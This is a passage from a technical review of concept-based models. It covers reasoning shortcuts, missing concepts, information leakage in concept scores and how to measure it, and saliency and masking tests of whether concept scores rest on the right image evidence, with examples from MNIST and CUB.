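Concept labels are expensive, so developers would like features to acquire the right meanings without them. One line of research tried to recover separate factors from unlabelled data alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data. For example, suppose a and b are independent factors with the same bell-shaped (normal) distribution around zero. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution. Each of them mixes both factors, but nothing in the unlabelled data distinguishes the original pair from the mixed one.

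Locatello and colleagues also found in experiments that identifying well-disentangled models seems to require some supervision. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that disentanglement metrics sometimes differ in what counts as disentangled.

A two-stage model without concept labels usually still has the correct answers for the final task. Even when the head follows a known rule, these answers are often not enough to give the features the right meanings. For example, suppose c₁ and c₂ are yes-or-no concepts and the rule is y = c₁ XOR c₂, which gives 1 when exactly one of the concepts is 1. Suppose also that the extractor gets both concepts wrong every time. The table compares this case with the rule AND, which gives 1 only when both concepts are 1.

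| True c₁, c₂ | Inverted scores | XOR, true | XOR, inverted | AND, true | AND, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With XOR, the inverted extractor predicts every label correctly even though its concept accuracy is 0%. More data would not reveal the inversion, because the table already contains every possible case. With AND, the inverted extractor gets two of the four cases wrong, so training would change the extractor.

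In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call such a solution a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the model fits the training labels as well as any model can but its concepts differ from the true ones. They show how to count the shortcuts a task allows by listing every way of converting true concepts into scores and keeping those for which the head gives the right answer on every combination in the training data. All of these except the correct one are shortcuts.

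For the two-concept XOR, the extractor can map each of the four true pairs to either of the two pairs with the same answer, which gives 2⁴ = 16 extractors, of which 15 are shortcuts. AND allows more shortcuts if the extractor can treat each pair as a whole. The extractor must map (1, 1) to itself, but it can map each of the other three pairs to any of those three, which gives 3³ = 27 extractors, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the extractor must compute each score from its own concept alone, AND allows only the correct extractor, while XOR allows the correct one and one that inverts both concepts.

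For XOR, the inverted mapping remains a solution because flipping both inputs never changes the result. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts in general to symmetries of this kind in the constraints. In its main example, addition constraints tie four network outputs to four digit concepts, and a model can swap the concepts 1 and 2 without breaking any constraint. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, describes shortcuts as unintended but optimal remappings of concepts. Because a shortcut is already optimal, further training on the same objective does not push the model away from it.

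### How often do trained models take shortcuts?

Marconato and colleagues tested neurosymbolic predictors, two-stage models that combine a neural extractor with given logical rules and usually train without concept labels. They compared DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which apply the rules in different ways.

The first experiment used every possible combination of concepts, so gaps in the data could not explain any shortcuts the models learned. The two tasks were computing the XOR of three bits and adding two digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. For each system, models were trained until 30 of them fitted the labels almost perfectly. On XOR, all of the models had learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models had learned one, as had 82.9% for Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

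When the researchers forced the extractors to be disentangled, the share fell to zero in every case. One way to do this, which they recommend for digits, is to apply the same small network to each input separately. With three bits, such a network can't invert one bit without inverting all of them, and inverting all three reverses the label. With two bits, it could invert both and still predict every label correctly, so the success on three bits doesn't carry over to the two-concept XOR in the table.

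Disentanglement also failed when the training data had gaps. In a second addition task, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can therefore swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. All three systems had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.99 for the sums but below 0.01 for the digits. Adding some concept labels raised Semantic Loss's digit score to about 0.2 and left the other two near zero. Combining those labels with a penalty that encourages the model to use all the digits brought Logic Tensor Networks to 0.99 and DeepProbLog to 0.88, but Semantic Loss only to 0.42.

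A second task that uses the same concepts can help more. With only three pairs of digits to learn from, models that predicted the sum recognised essentially none of the digits. Models that predicted the product had digit scores from 0.38 to 0.78, and models that predicted both reached at least 0.98. Each task rules out remappings that the other allows, but developers can't always find a second task with the same concepts.

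The same problem appeared with real driving scenes. The BDD-OIA dataset describes each scene with 21 yes-or-no concepts, and the model must decide which of four actions, such as stopping or turning left, are possible. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog reached an F1 score of 0.71 for the actions and 0.39 for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to about 0.6 and lowered the action score to 0.68. An extractor trained with full concept labels also reached only about 0.6, so shortcuts do not explain the whole shortfall, and part of it reflects concepts that are hard to recognise or poor labels. Marconato and colleagues blame poor labels for the shortfall on left turns.

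A shortcut can be harmless until someone reuses the concepts. In an example from the same work, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, and its extractor reports pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should. But if the developer reuses the extractor in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians during one.

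### When can training recover the meanings?

The heads in those experiments had fixed rules, but a CBM usually learns its head from data. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show that learning the head creates far more shortcuts, because the extractor and the head can be wrong together. Their main task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts if the rule is given and about 100,000 if the model must learn it.

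They count meanings as recovered if each learned concept corresponds to one true concept, even if the concepts are reordered or their values renamed, and the head undoes these changes before applying the right rule. This is more lenient than the definition used for the fixed-rule systems. The inverted XOR extractor passes because XOR gives the same output when both inputs are inverted. Its predictions are always correct, but a user who reads its scores by their printed names will misread every concept.

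Bortolotti and colleagues prove that training recovers the meanings in this sense under the following conditions:

- the input determines the true concepts without ambiguity;
- the true concepts determine the label;
- training reaches the best possible fit to the labels;
- the head never becomes more confident when the extractor spreads its probability over concept combinations that lead to different answers;
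- the task allows no deterministic shortcut, meaning one that always converts the same true concepts into the same scores.

The first condition excludes many photographs and scans. A branch may hide a bird's beak, and De Fauw and colleagues found that parts of a retinal scan can fit several tissue types. To check the last condition, a developer must know the true concepts, the true rule, and which combinations occur in the data. Researchers can check this for digits, but for bird photographs or medical scans, the theorem is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than as a test.

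The experiments agree with the theory. Adding two digits provably allows no shortcuts in this setting, and a CBM trained without concept labels recognised the digits with an F1 score of 0.99. On the odd-or-even task, the same kind of model scored 0.90 for the answers but 0.09 for the digits. On images of simple objects from the Clevr dataset, it scored 0.99 for the answers and 0.19 for the concepts. The models tended to merge several true concepts into one, since the odd-or-even task requires only each digit's parity. Concept labels helped, but several popular remedies, including a penalty for failing to reconstruct the input, improved neither the concepts nor the learned rule.

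The CBMs of Koh and colleagues have concept labels for every training image, which blocks most of these shortcuts. Full labels provably prevent the extractor from learning the wrong concepts, at least for the combinations they cover, but they don't ensure that the head learns the right rule. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on pairs in which both digits were odd, both were even, or an odd digit came before an even one, then tested it on pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. A model could fit the training pairs by coding odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0 and subtracting the second code from the first, but this would give −1 on the new pairs. Without concept labels, the F1 score for the answers fell from 0.99 on familiar pairs to 0.01 on the new ones. With full concept labels, the score on the new pairs was 0.40. It reached 0.97 when they also trained the head on true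 concepts paired with correct answers, much as Koh and colleagues do in independent training.

### A missing concept can distort the others

All of this assumes the list of concepts is adequate. If it lacks something the task depends on, the concepts on the list may not relate to one another as people expect. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. She expects one to grow as the other shrinks, but if she dives into the ocean, both shrink. Her concepts seem to contradict each other because she has no concept of depth.

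They call this contradiction concept frustration, borrowing "frustration" from physics. To detect it, they compare the concepts of a CBM with unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each concept and each unnamed feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. They also train an ordinary classifier on the same activations and use it to judge which directions matter to the task.

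The similarity of two directions u and v is

S(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv),

where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over inputs near the classifier's decision boundary. Here p is the classifier's predicted probability and g is the gradient of its logit, which gives the direction that changes the answer fastest. S is close to 1 if u and v tend to push the answer the same way, and close to −1 if they push it in opposite ways.

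Two known concepts a and b are frustrated by an unnamed feature d if S(a, b) has a different sign from S(a, d) × S(b, d). For the traveller, the two distances are negatively related to each other, but both are also negatively related to depth, which would normally mean that they rise and fall together. The strength of a pair's frustration is the largest absolute value of S(a, d) × S(b, d) among the unnamed features that frustrate it. Averaging this strength over all pairs of known concepts gives a score between 0 and 1 for the whole model.

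In 50 simulations of each geometry, this score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.005), while a version of the score that ignored the task showed no clear difference (p = 0.118). Parisini and colleagues then generated 600 artificial datasets, controlling how a missing concept related to the known ones. When the missing concept contradicted the known ones, CBMs predicted both the task and the known concepts less accurately, and the relations among the predicted concepts were further from the true relations. An ordinary classifier did about as well whether the missing concept contradicted or reinforced the known ones, so the contradiction had not simply made the task harder.

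They also tried the measure on real data. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using positive and negative sentiment, with sentiment intensity as the missing concept. The other was to tell gulls from terns in CUB using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the missing concept. In both tasks, frustration between the first two concepts fell when they added the missing concept.

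This evidence is thin because each comparison rests on ten cross-validation splits of one dataset, and both p-values were 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also chose concepts they already knew were in conflict. The results suggest that adding a known missing concept can reduce conflict among the others, but nobody has yet used a high frustration score to find a missing concept that wasn't already known. Even if the score pointed to the right unnamed feature, a person would still have to work out what that feature meant.

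## What else can a concept score carry?

A concept score can agree with every human label and still contain information unrelated to its concept, which researchers call leakage. An example is the "thick beak" score that is higher for black birds than for brown ones. A user who sees "thick beak: 0.95" will assume it describes the beak, but the head's prediction may also depend on the information about plumage in that score.

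### Hiding a label in the decimals

Suppose half of all images show a concept C and half have the label Y = 1. The two are independent, so knowing C doesn't help anyone guess Y. An extractor outputs these scores:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C absent | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C present | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Concept accuracy is 100%, because the score is above 0.5 exactly when C is present. A decision tree with three thresholds can also recover Y from the score without error. It first splits at 0.5, then predicts Y = 1 for scores above 0.85 in the upper branch and above 0.15 in the lower branch. C has no bearing on Y, and the tree works only because the extractor has encoded the label in the score's exact value. But the tree is easy to read, and a reader would naturally conclude that Y depends on how strongly C is present.

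Mutual information puts a number on this. It is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about A, called its entropy, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In the example, H(Y) is one bit. Knowing C leaves it at one bit, so C carries no information about Y. Knowing the score reduces it to zero, so the score carries one bit.

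Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage by comparing a score ĉᵢ with the true concept cᵢ:

- Task leakage: the score has more mutual information with the label than the true concept has, or I(ĉᵢ; Y) > I(cᵢ; Y).
- Inter-concept leakage: the score has more mutual information with another concept than the true concept has, or I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ).

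The comparison is necessary because even a perfect beak score helps to predict a bird's species and colour. Only the excess counts as leakage.

### Detectors for 4 and 5 that help tell odd from even

Margeloiu and colleagues reported in 2021 that concept scores contain extra information. They attributed this to joint training, in which the task loss can reshape the extractor, and suggested training the extractor without the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this isn't enough to keep the extra information out.

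In one experiment, researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the MNIST digits, kept equal numbers of odd and even digits, and trained an extractor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were absent from every image, so the true concept labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The researchers then froze the extractor and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using the two concept scores. The head was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

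The scores helped because they varied from image to image, even though every correct answer was "absent". A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary the extractor learned, and different digits lie at different distances. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone distinguished odd from even digits in 86% of cases.

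Scores for meaningless concepts can also help the head predict the label. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of possible images with random planes and counted a concept as present when an image lay on a particular side of one plane. They used only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and again trained the extractor before the head. The table shows how often the head correctly identified a digit as odd or even, averaged over ten runs.

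| Random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The two columns differ because soft scores carry extra information. But yes-or-no values also beat guessing, since even a random plane tends to have more of some digits on one side. A long list of features can therefore support accurate predictions even when none of them means anything to a person. This isn't leakage under the definitions above, because the true values themselves carry the information.

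Leakage helps the model more when the concept set is incomplete. In another experiment, each example had three hidden numbers, independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the model had to decide whether at least two were positive. The concept set included only the signs of the first two numbers. Those signs determine the answer only when they agree, which happens half the time, so guessing in the other cases would give 75% accuracy overall. A jointly trained CBM with just these two concept scores was more than 90% accurate.

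The missing sign had leaked into both scores. Mahinpei and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score carries no information. Each score predicted its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.97 and the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75. They then added a third, unlabelled score, hoping it would absorb the missing sign. It didn't do so consistently, and the two named scores still predicted the missing sign with AUCs just under 0.7.

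They also tested concept whitening, a method that makes a network's features uncorrelated and aligns some of them with named concepts. In a model trained on the digits 1 to 6, a probe could recognise 1s, 2s or 3s from any single whitened feature with over 95% accuracy. One reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If v is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then v and v² have zero correlation, although v determines v². Another reason is that each feature was a grid of numbers, while the usual checks used only a single summary of it.

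### Why training doesn't keep other information out

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each concept to be recoverable from its own part of the representation, but it allows that part to carry other information too. In the extreme case, one score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective, as long as the concept could be read from it.

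Logits can carry extra information with almost no effect on the usual concept loss. If "thick beak" is present, a logit of 5 gives a probability of 99.3% and a loss of about 0.007, while a logit of 8 gives 99.97% and about 0.0003. The extractor can therefore use 5 for some birds and 8 for others, and the head receives that difference of 3. In the earlier raven example, adding 3 to the total would raise the probability of "raven" from 37% to 92%.

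### Two ways to measure leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage one score at a time. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)).

CTL is 0 if the score has no more information about the label than the true concept has, and at most 1. In the decimal example it is 1. A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), shows whether two scores share more information with each other than the two true concepts do. Averaging CTL over concepts and ICL over pairs of concepts gives one value of each for the model.

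Soft scores rarely repeat exactly, so counting how often each value occurs can't give their mutual information. Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour method instead. For each example, they find the three others closest on both variables together, then count how many examples are at least as close on each variable alone. If many examples are close on one variable but not on the other, the two variables share little information.

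These measures detect differences that accuracy misses. On images of simple three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs that differed only in λ, the weight on the concept loss. Both had 100% concept and task accuracy. When the researchers replaced all the scores with the true concept values, one model performed as well as a head trained on true values, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. The second model also had clearly higher CTL and ICL.

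Across eight datasets or versions of datasets, models with higher CTL tended to lose more accuracy in this way. The correlation was 0.72 on CUB and ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 overall. This supports the measure, but accuracy loss is an imperfect check on it. Parisini and colleagues point out that a loss of accuracy after correction shows that leakage has occurred, but the absence of a loss doesn't rule it out.

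Looking at scores one or two at a time can also miss information. Suppose a random bit R is hidden in one score and R XOR Y is hidden in another. Together the two scores reveal Y completely. But neither score alone gives any information about Y, and the hidden bits are independent of each other, so they add nothing to CTL or ICL.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by considering all the scores together. They measure

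I(Y; ĉ | c) = H(Y | c) − H(Y | ĉ, c),

the information that the scores add about the label for someone who already knows every true concept. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. They adjust both so that their stated confidence matches how often they are right, and then compare their average log loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. In the decimal example, the first classifier can only guess and has a loss of one bit, the second has a loss of zero, and the difference is the leaked bit.

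Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. They varied the number of examples from 500 to 10,000, the number of concepts from 50 to 200, and the amount of noise. In nearly every setting, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell, but they were less stable with more noise or fewer examples. Some estimates were negative in the smallest setting, although the true amount of information can't be negative. Stability also depended on the classifier, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the most stable results. These tests show that the estimates follow the right trend, but they don't show that each estimate is the right size. For example, if the first classifier makes poor use of the true concepts, the scores may seem to add information that the concepts already contained. Makonnen and colleagues left tests on real-world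 datasets to later work.

Their measure has another limitation. If the true concepts determine the label, H(Y | c) is zero, so the measure must also be zero, whatever the scores contain. This applies to CUB with its usual 112 attributes, where Parisini and colleagues found that a head trained on the true attribute labels identifies every species correctly. The "thick beak" score could therefore encode the species without increasing this measure, though CTL could detect it.

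Both measures need true concept labels, and both are harder to use when each concept has a vector. The bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions, so Parisini and colleagues could not subtract a value for a yes-or-no concept from a value for a 16-number CEM vector, and compared CEMs with one another instead. Models whose vectors carried more information about the task label had higher task accuracy, while concept accuracy had no such relation to it. Stronger concept supervision also increased the information that each vector carried about other concepts. These results fit an earlier finding by the designers of CEMs, who removed up to 90% of the CUB concepts and saw almost no change in task accuracy.

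The random corrections in CEM training can also cause leakage. They select the vector that matches the concept's true state, so the model can predict the label better by putting more label information into that vector than into the other. Parisini and colleagues found this leakage on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

### A simple head can make leakage worse

Parisini and colleagues also used their measures to look for the causes of leakage. Leakage increased when the concept loss had a low weight and when the scores were logits instead of probabilities. Raising the weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and with very high weights the models sometimes failed to learn the task or leaked more again. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

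A head that was too simple for the task increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. In one artificial task, three concepts fully determined the answer, but not through a weighted sum, so a linear head trained on the true concepts was right in only 69% of cases. Joint training can overcome this limit by distorting the scores until a weighted sum of them gives the right answer. The head remains just as readable, but the extractor now does part of the head's calculation. Developers who choose a simple head for interpretability may therefore make the features less faithful to their names.

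### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. In the decimal example, this removes all the information about Y. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar result on two datasets whose concepts were designed to carry no information about the label. A CBM with soft scores was still highly accurate, but the accuracy of one with rounded scores dropped to about 50%, as it should with uninformative concepts.

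Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with rounded scores as free of leakage, but Makonnen and colleagues hold that some can remain. A rounded score can still leak information through its errors. Suppose Y = 0 and Y = 1 are equally likely, and the score is wrong for 3% of images, all of which have Y = 1. For someone who knows the true concept, the errors carry about 0.03 bits of information about Y. This is much less than the full bit in the decimal example, although many scores together could carry more.

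One drawback of rounding is that it hides the extractor's uncertainty, because the head receives 1 for both 0.51 and 0.99. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* recovers some of this information with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off. Averaging the rounded results kept accuracy near 50% when the concepts were uninformative, but improved it on tasks where uncertainty about concepts mattered. Averaging soft scores over the same runs gave higher accuracy, part of which the paper attributes to leakage.

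The other drawback is that the model loses any accuracy that came from leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that a head trained on the true concept labels identified 84% of birds correctly when CUB was reduced to 22 of its 112 concepts, compared with 100% with all of them. For skin lesions, keeping 10 of 18 concepts lowered the figure from 99.9% to 84%. A developer can run this check before training an extractor. If even a flexible head performs poorly on the true concepts, the list is incomplete, and a model that later does much better must be using information beyond the listed concepts.

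In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed models with hard concepts, as well as an autoregressive version whose extractor predicts concepts one after another, using its earlier predictions. For example, if it has predicted that a bird has black wings, it can use that to predict the color of the bird's back. This lets the model represent real relations between concepts without encoding them in the decimals of the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues expect such designs to reduce inter-concept leakage, but warn that they don't prevent task leakage if the concepts stay soft and the extractor is trained jointly with the head or before it.

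Havasi and colleagues also explored adding a side channel when the concept list is incomplete. The head receives some unnamed features along with the concept scores, so the scores no longer have to carry the missing information. But the prediction then uses information that the displayed scores don't show. Parisini and colleagues warn that the head may rely so heavily on the unnamed features that the model becomes equivalent to an ordinary network. The experiment with the missing sign also suggests that the named scores may keep leaking even when other features could carry the information.

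Almudévar and colleagues instead change the training objective, adding a penalty for information in each score that its concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalise the score's squared distance from that target. The two logits in the earlier example, 5 and 8, had nearly the same concept loss, but their squared distances from 3 are 4 and 25. The penalty therefore encourages the extractor to give every thick beak the same score. Random noise added during training also makes small differences between scores harder for the head to use.

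If this penalty worked perfectly, each score would depend on the image only through its concept, and no head could predict the label better from the scores than from the true concepts. In the task with the missing sign, accuracy would fall from over 90% to at most 75%. A weaker penalty would preserve more accuracy but also more leakage, so the developer has to choose a balance.

No remedy can avoid this trade-off when the concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that on CUB, removing concepts reduces accuracy most for models that limit task leakage, and argues that some leakage is benign. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that the conditions behind this claim are not enough to make corrections safe.

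### High accuracy with random strings as concepts

The problem persists in newer models that take their concepts from text. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave such models concept lists unrelated to the images. Some lists contained random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and others contained terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

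In these models, a pretrained network converts the image into an embedding, a list of numbers e. The concept scores are weighted sums of those numbers, W₁e, and the head computes weighted sums of the scores, W₂W₁e. Multiplying the two tables of weights gives a single table W, so the model is equivalent to We, a linear classifier on the embedding. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant. This is true if there are enough distinct concepts to preserve everything in the embedding, since the head can then undo the first step. With fewer concepts, the scores lose some of that information, so the choice of concepts can still affect accuracy.

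Before training, Tapli and colleagues propose measuring how selectively the images activate the concepts on a list. With a relevant list, each image should activate a few concepts strongly, while random strings produce a more even spread. This measure can help reject a bad list, but it doesn't show what else a relevant concept's score contains.

They also insert a non-linear step into the extractor so that the two tables of weights no longer collapse into one. This does not guarantee, as they claim, that predictions genuinely depend on the concepts, because the extractors of Mahinpei and colleagues were already non-linear and still passed enough information through 100 random concepts to reach 92% accuracy. Their recommendation to compare relevant concept lists with irrelevant ones is useful for any design, because if a model does equally well with nonsense concepts, its accuracy with sensible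 ones is no evidence that the concepts' meanings matter.

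## Does a concept score respond to the evidence a person would look for?

Measures of leakage compare concept scores with labels but don't check which part of the image produced a score. Suppose the birds with thick beaks in a dataset are exactly the birds with dark legs, and an extractor computes "thick beak" from the legs. The score carries no more information than the true concept does, so there is no leakage, but it would mislead a birder who thought it described the beak. A score is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept. Researchers test grounding by mapping the pixels that influence a score, checking whether the strongest influence lies near the right body part, and hiding that part to see whether the score changes.

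### Saliency maps that cover the whole bird

A saliency map colours each pixel by its influence on a score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x′, such as random noise, and turns it gradually into the photograph x. The influence of pixel i on a score g is

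(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂g/∂xᵢ along the way from x′ to x).

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) applied all three methods to CBMs trained on CUB. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the methods highlighted the leg. The models predicted the concepts correctly in these images, so concept accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

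Independent training, which keeps the task loss away from the extractor, reduced leakage but did not improve the maps. On CUB, the score for "leg color" still did not visibly depend on the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues tested leakage on the knee x-rays by training models with only one concept each. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 on the arthritis grade, far below the 0.59 to 0.80 of a predictor given the concept's true value, so their scores must have carried other information about the grade. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those of the predictor with true values, so independent training removed most of this extra information.

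These maps are weak evidence by themselves. Margeloiu and colleagues show a few example images rather than a measurement over the whole dataset, and they suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. A map can also mislead. Suppose a and b measure, from 0 to 1, how much white an extractor detects on a bird's head and tail, and its "white tail" score is a + b − ab. When both are 1, the score is 1, and a slight change to either one has no effect because the other keeps the score at its maximum. A gradient map would therefore be blank at the head and tail, even though the score depends only on those two places.

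Integrated Gradients handles this case correctly, giving each part half the credit if the baseline has no white in either place. But its results depend on the baseline. If the baseline is all black, a black pixel is the same in the baseline and the photograph, so it gets no credit for a "black wing" score. Margeloiu and colleagues used a random-noise baseline, which avoids this error.

### Comparing the peak with the annotated part

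CUB's makers marked the positions of 15 body parts in the photographs, so a researcher can check a map against them automatically. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark on this check in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They crop each photograph to the bird and produce a map for each concept present with Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients to find the important locations in the grid of features from a late layer of the network. They enlarge the map to the size of the image, draw a 90-pixel square around its highest point, and check whether the square contains the annotated part. The final score is the percentage of images in which it does, averaged over concepts.

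Standard CBMs scored between 11.7% and 26.2%, depending on which of eight image networks was used as the extractor. In one photograph, the map for "gray forehead" peaked on the bird's underside. Removing the head from the picture lowered the concept's probability only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

The low scores could mean either that the extractors rely on the wrong parts or that Grad-CAM++ gives a poor picture of what they rely on. If the images were 224 pixels wide and high, a common size for these networks, the square would cover about 16% of the image, and a randomly placed square would contain a given point near the centre about 16% of the time. The three transformer extractors scored only 11.7% to 13.7%. A map that does no better than chance may be weak evidence about the model. Huang and colleagues also note that a location in a late feature grid need not contain information about the same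 location in the image, and Grad-CAM++ assumes that it does.

Huang and colleagues' own model computes concepts by comparing image regions with learned prototypes, and scored 42.4% to 70.5%. Its maps come from the prototypes instead of Grad-CAM++, so part of the improvement may be due to the change of map. In a further test that avoids this problem, they blacked out the relevant body parts. Concept accuracy fell much more in the full model than in a simpler version of it, which suggests that the full model uses those parts more.

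Using only the highest point also ignores the rest of the map, so a map with one bright spot on the beak and a large, slightly dimmer area on the wing would pass a test for the beak. *OCCAM* (2026) uses measures that avoid this problem, including the share of the map that falls inside an outline of the correct region, but these measures require outlines instead of single points.

### Hiding the tail, or hiding something else

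Changing the image and running the extractor again tests a concept score without relying on a saliency map. This matters because earlier work had found saliency methods fragile, as Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* For each concept in CUB, they blacked out the area around the relevant body part and measured how much the score changed, then did the same with unrelated parts as a control. If "tail colour" depends on the tail, hiding the tail should change the score much more than hiding the head.

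Hiding the relevant part changed a standard CBM's concept score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. The difference was larger (0.144 compared with 0.095) on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. Filling the hidden area with average colours instead of black gave similar results on CUB.

Raman and colleagues think the extractor infers the tail's colour from the head and body, perhaps because some training photographs don't show the tail. They also prove that correlations between concepts make such inferences possible. Suppose s other concepts can serve as clues to tail colour. Each clue is available in at least a share β of images, and when available it indicates the right colour with a probability of at least 1 − α. An extractor that used only these clues could then keep its error rate at or below

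α + (1 − β)^s.

With ten clues, α = 0.02 and β = 0.3, the error is about 5%, even though the extractor never uses the tail. The term (1 − β)^s is the chance that no clue is available if the clues occur independently. They may not in real birds, so the error could be higher.

People make similar inferences. A birder who recognises a crow can say that its tail is black even if a branch hides the tail. But the birder has then inferred the tail's colour from the species, so the colour can't also be a reason for calling the bird a crow.

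Masking can also miss a part that the extractor uses. In the "white tail" example, hiding the tail leaves the score at 1 because the head still shows white. An unchanged score therefore means that the extractor did not need the hidden part in that image, though it may still have used it. A changed score can mislead because a black disc on a bird is unusual and may affect the extractor for reasons unrelated to the concept. Masking unrelated parts helps to separate the effect of the disc from the effect of hiding the part.

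A much harsher test uses a search procedure to find the changes outside the relevant region that alter the score most. Raman and colleagues tried this on simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. All the models had perfect concept accuracy, but the search could still change their scores by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. Correlations in the data can't explain this, because the shapes were independent of one another.

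The two tests can give different results for the same model. One seven-layer CBM failed the search test completely, with an average change of 1.0. It did well in the masking test, where hiding the relevant shape changed the score by 0.50 and hiding another shape changed it by 0.05. Masking is closer to what happens in ordinary photographs, where a branch can hide an animal's tail, while the search can produce images that no camera would take. A model that passes the masking test may therefore respond to the right evidence in ordinary photographs but still be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

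In the masking test on the simple shapes, a CEM's scores changed almost as much when an unrelated shape was hidden (0.355) as when the relevant one was (0.380). On CUB, they hardly changed in either case (0.034 and 0.035). These results are evidence against Raman and colleagues' suggestion to use models with richer concept representations, such as CEMs, which they made partly because those models did better in the search test.

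### One bird, two sets of labels

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed examination of grounding so far. It first compares the concept labels that Koh and colleagues assigned to each species by majority vote with the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph. The two sets agree on about 82% of all image-concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% among the roughly 55% of pairs where the crowdworker was certain.

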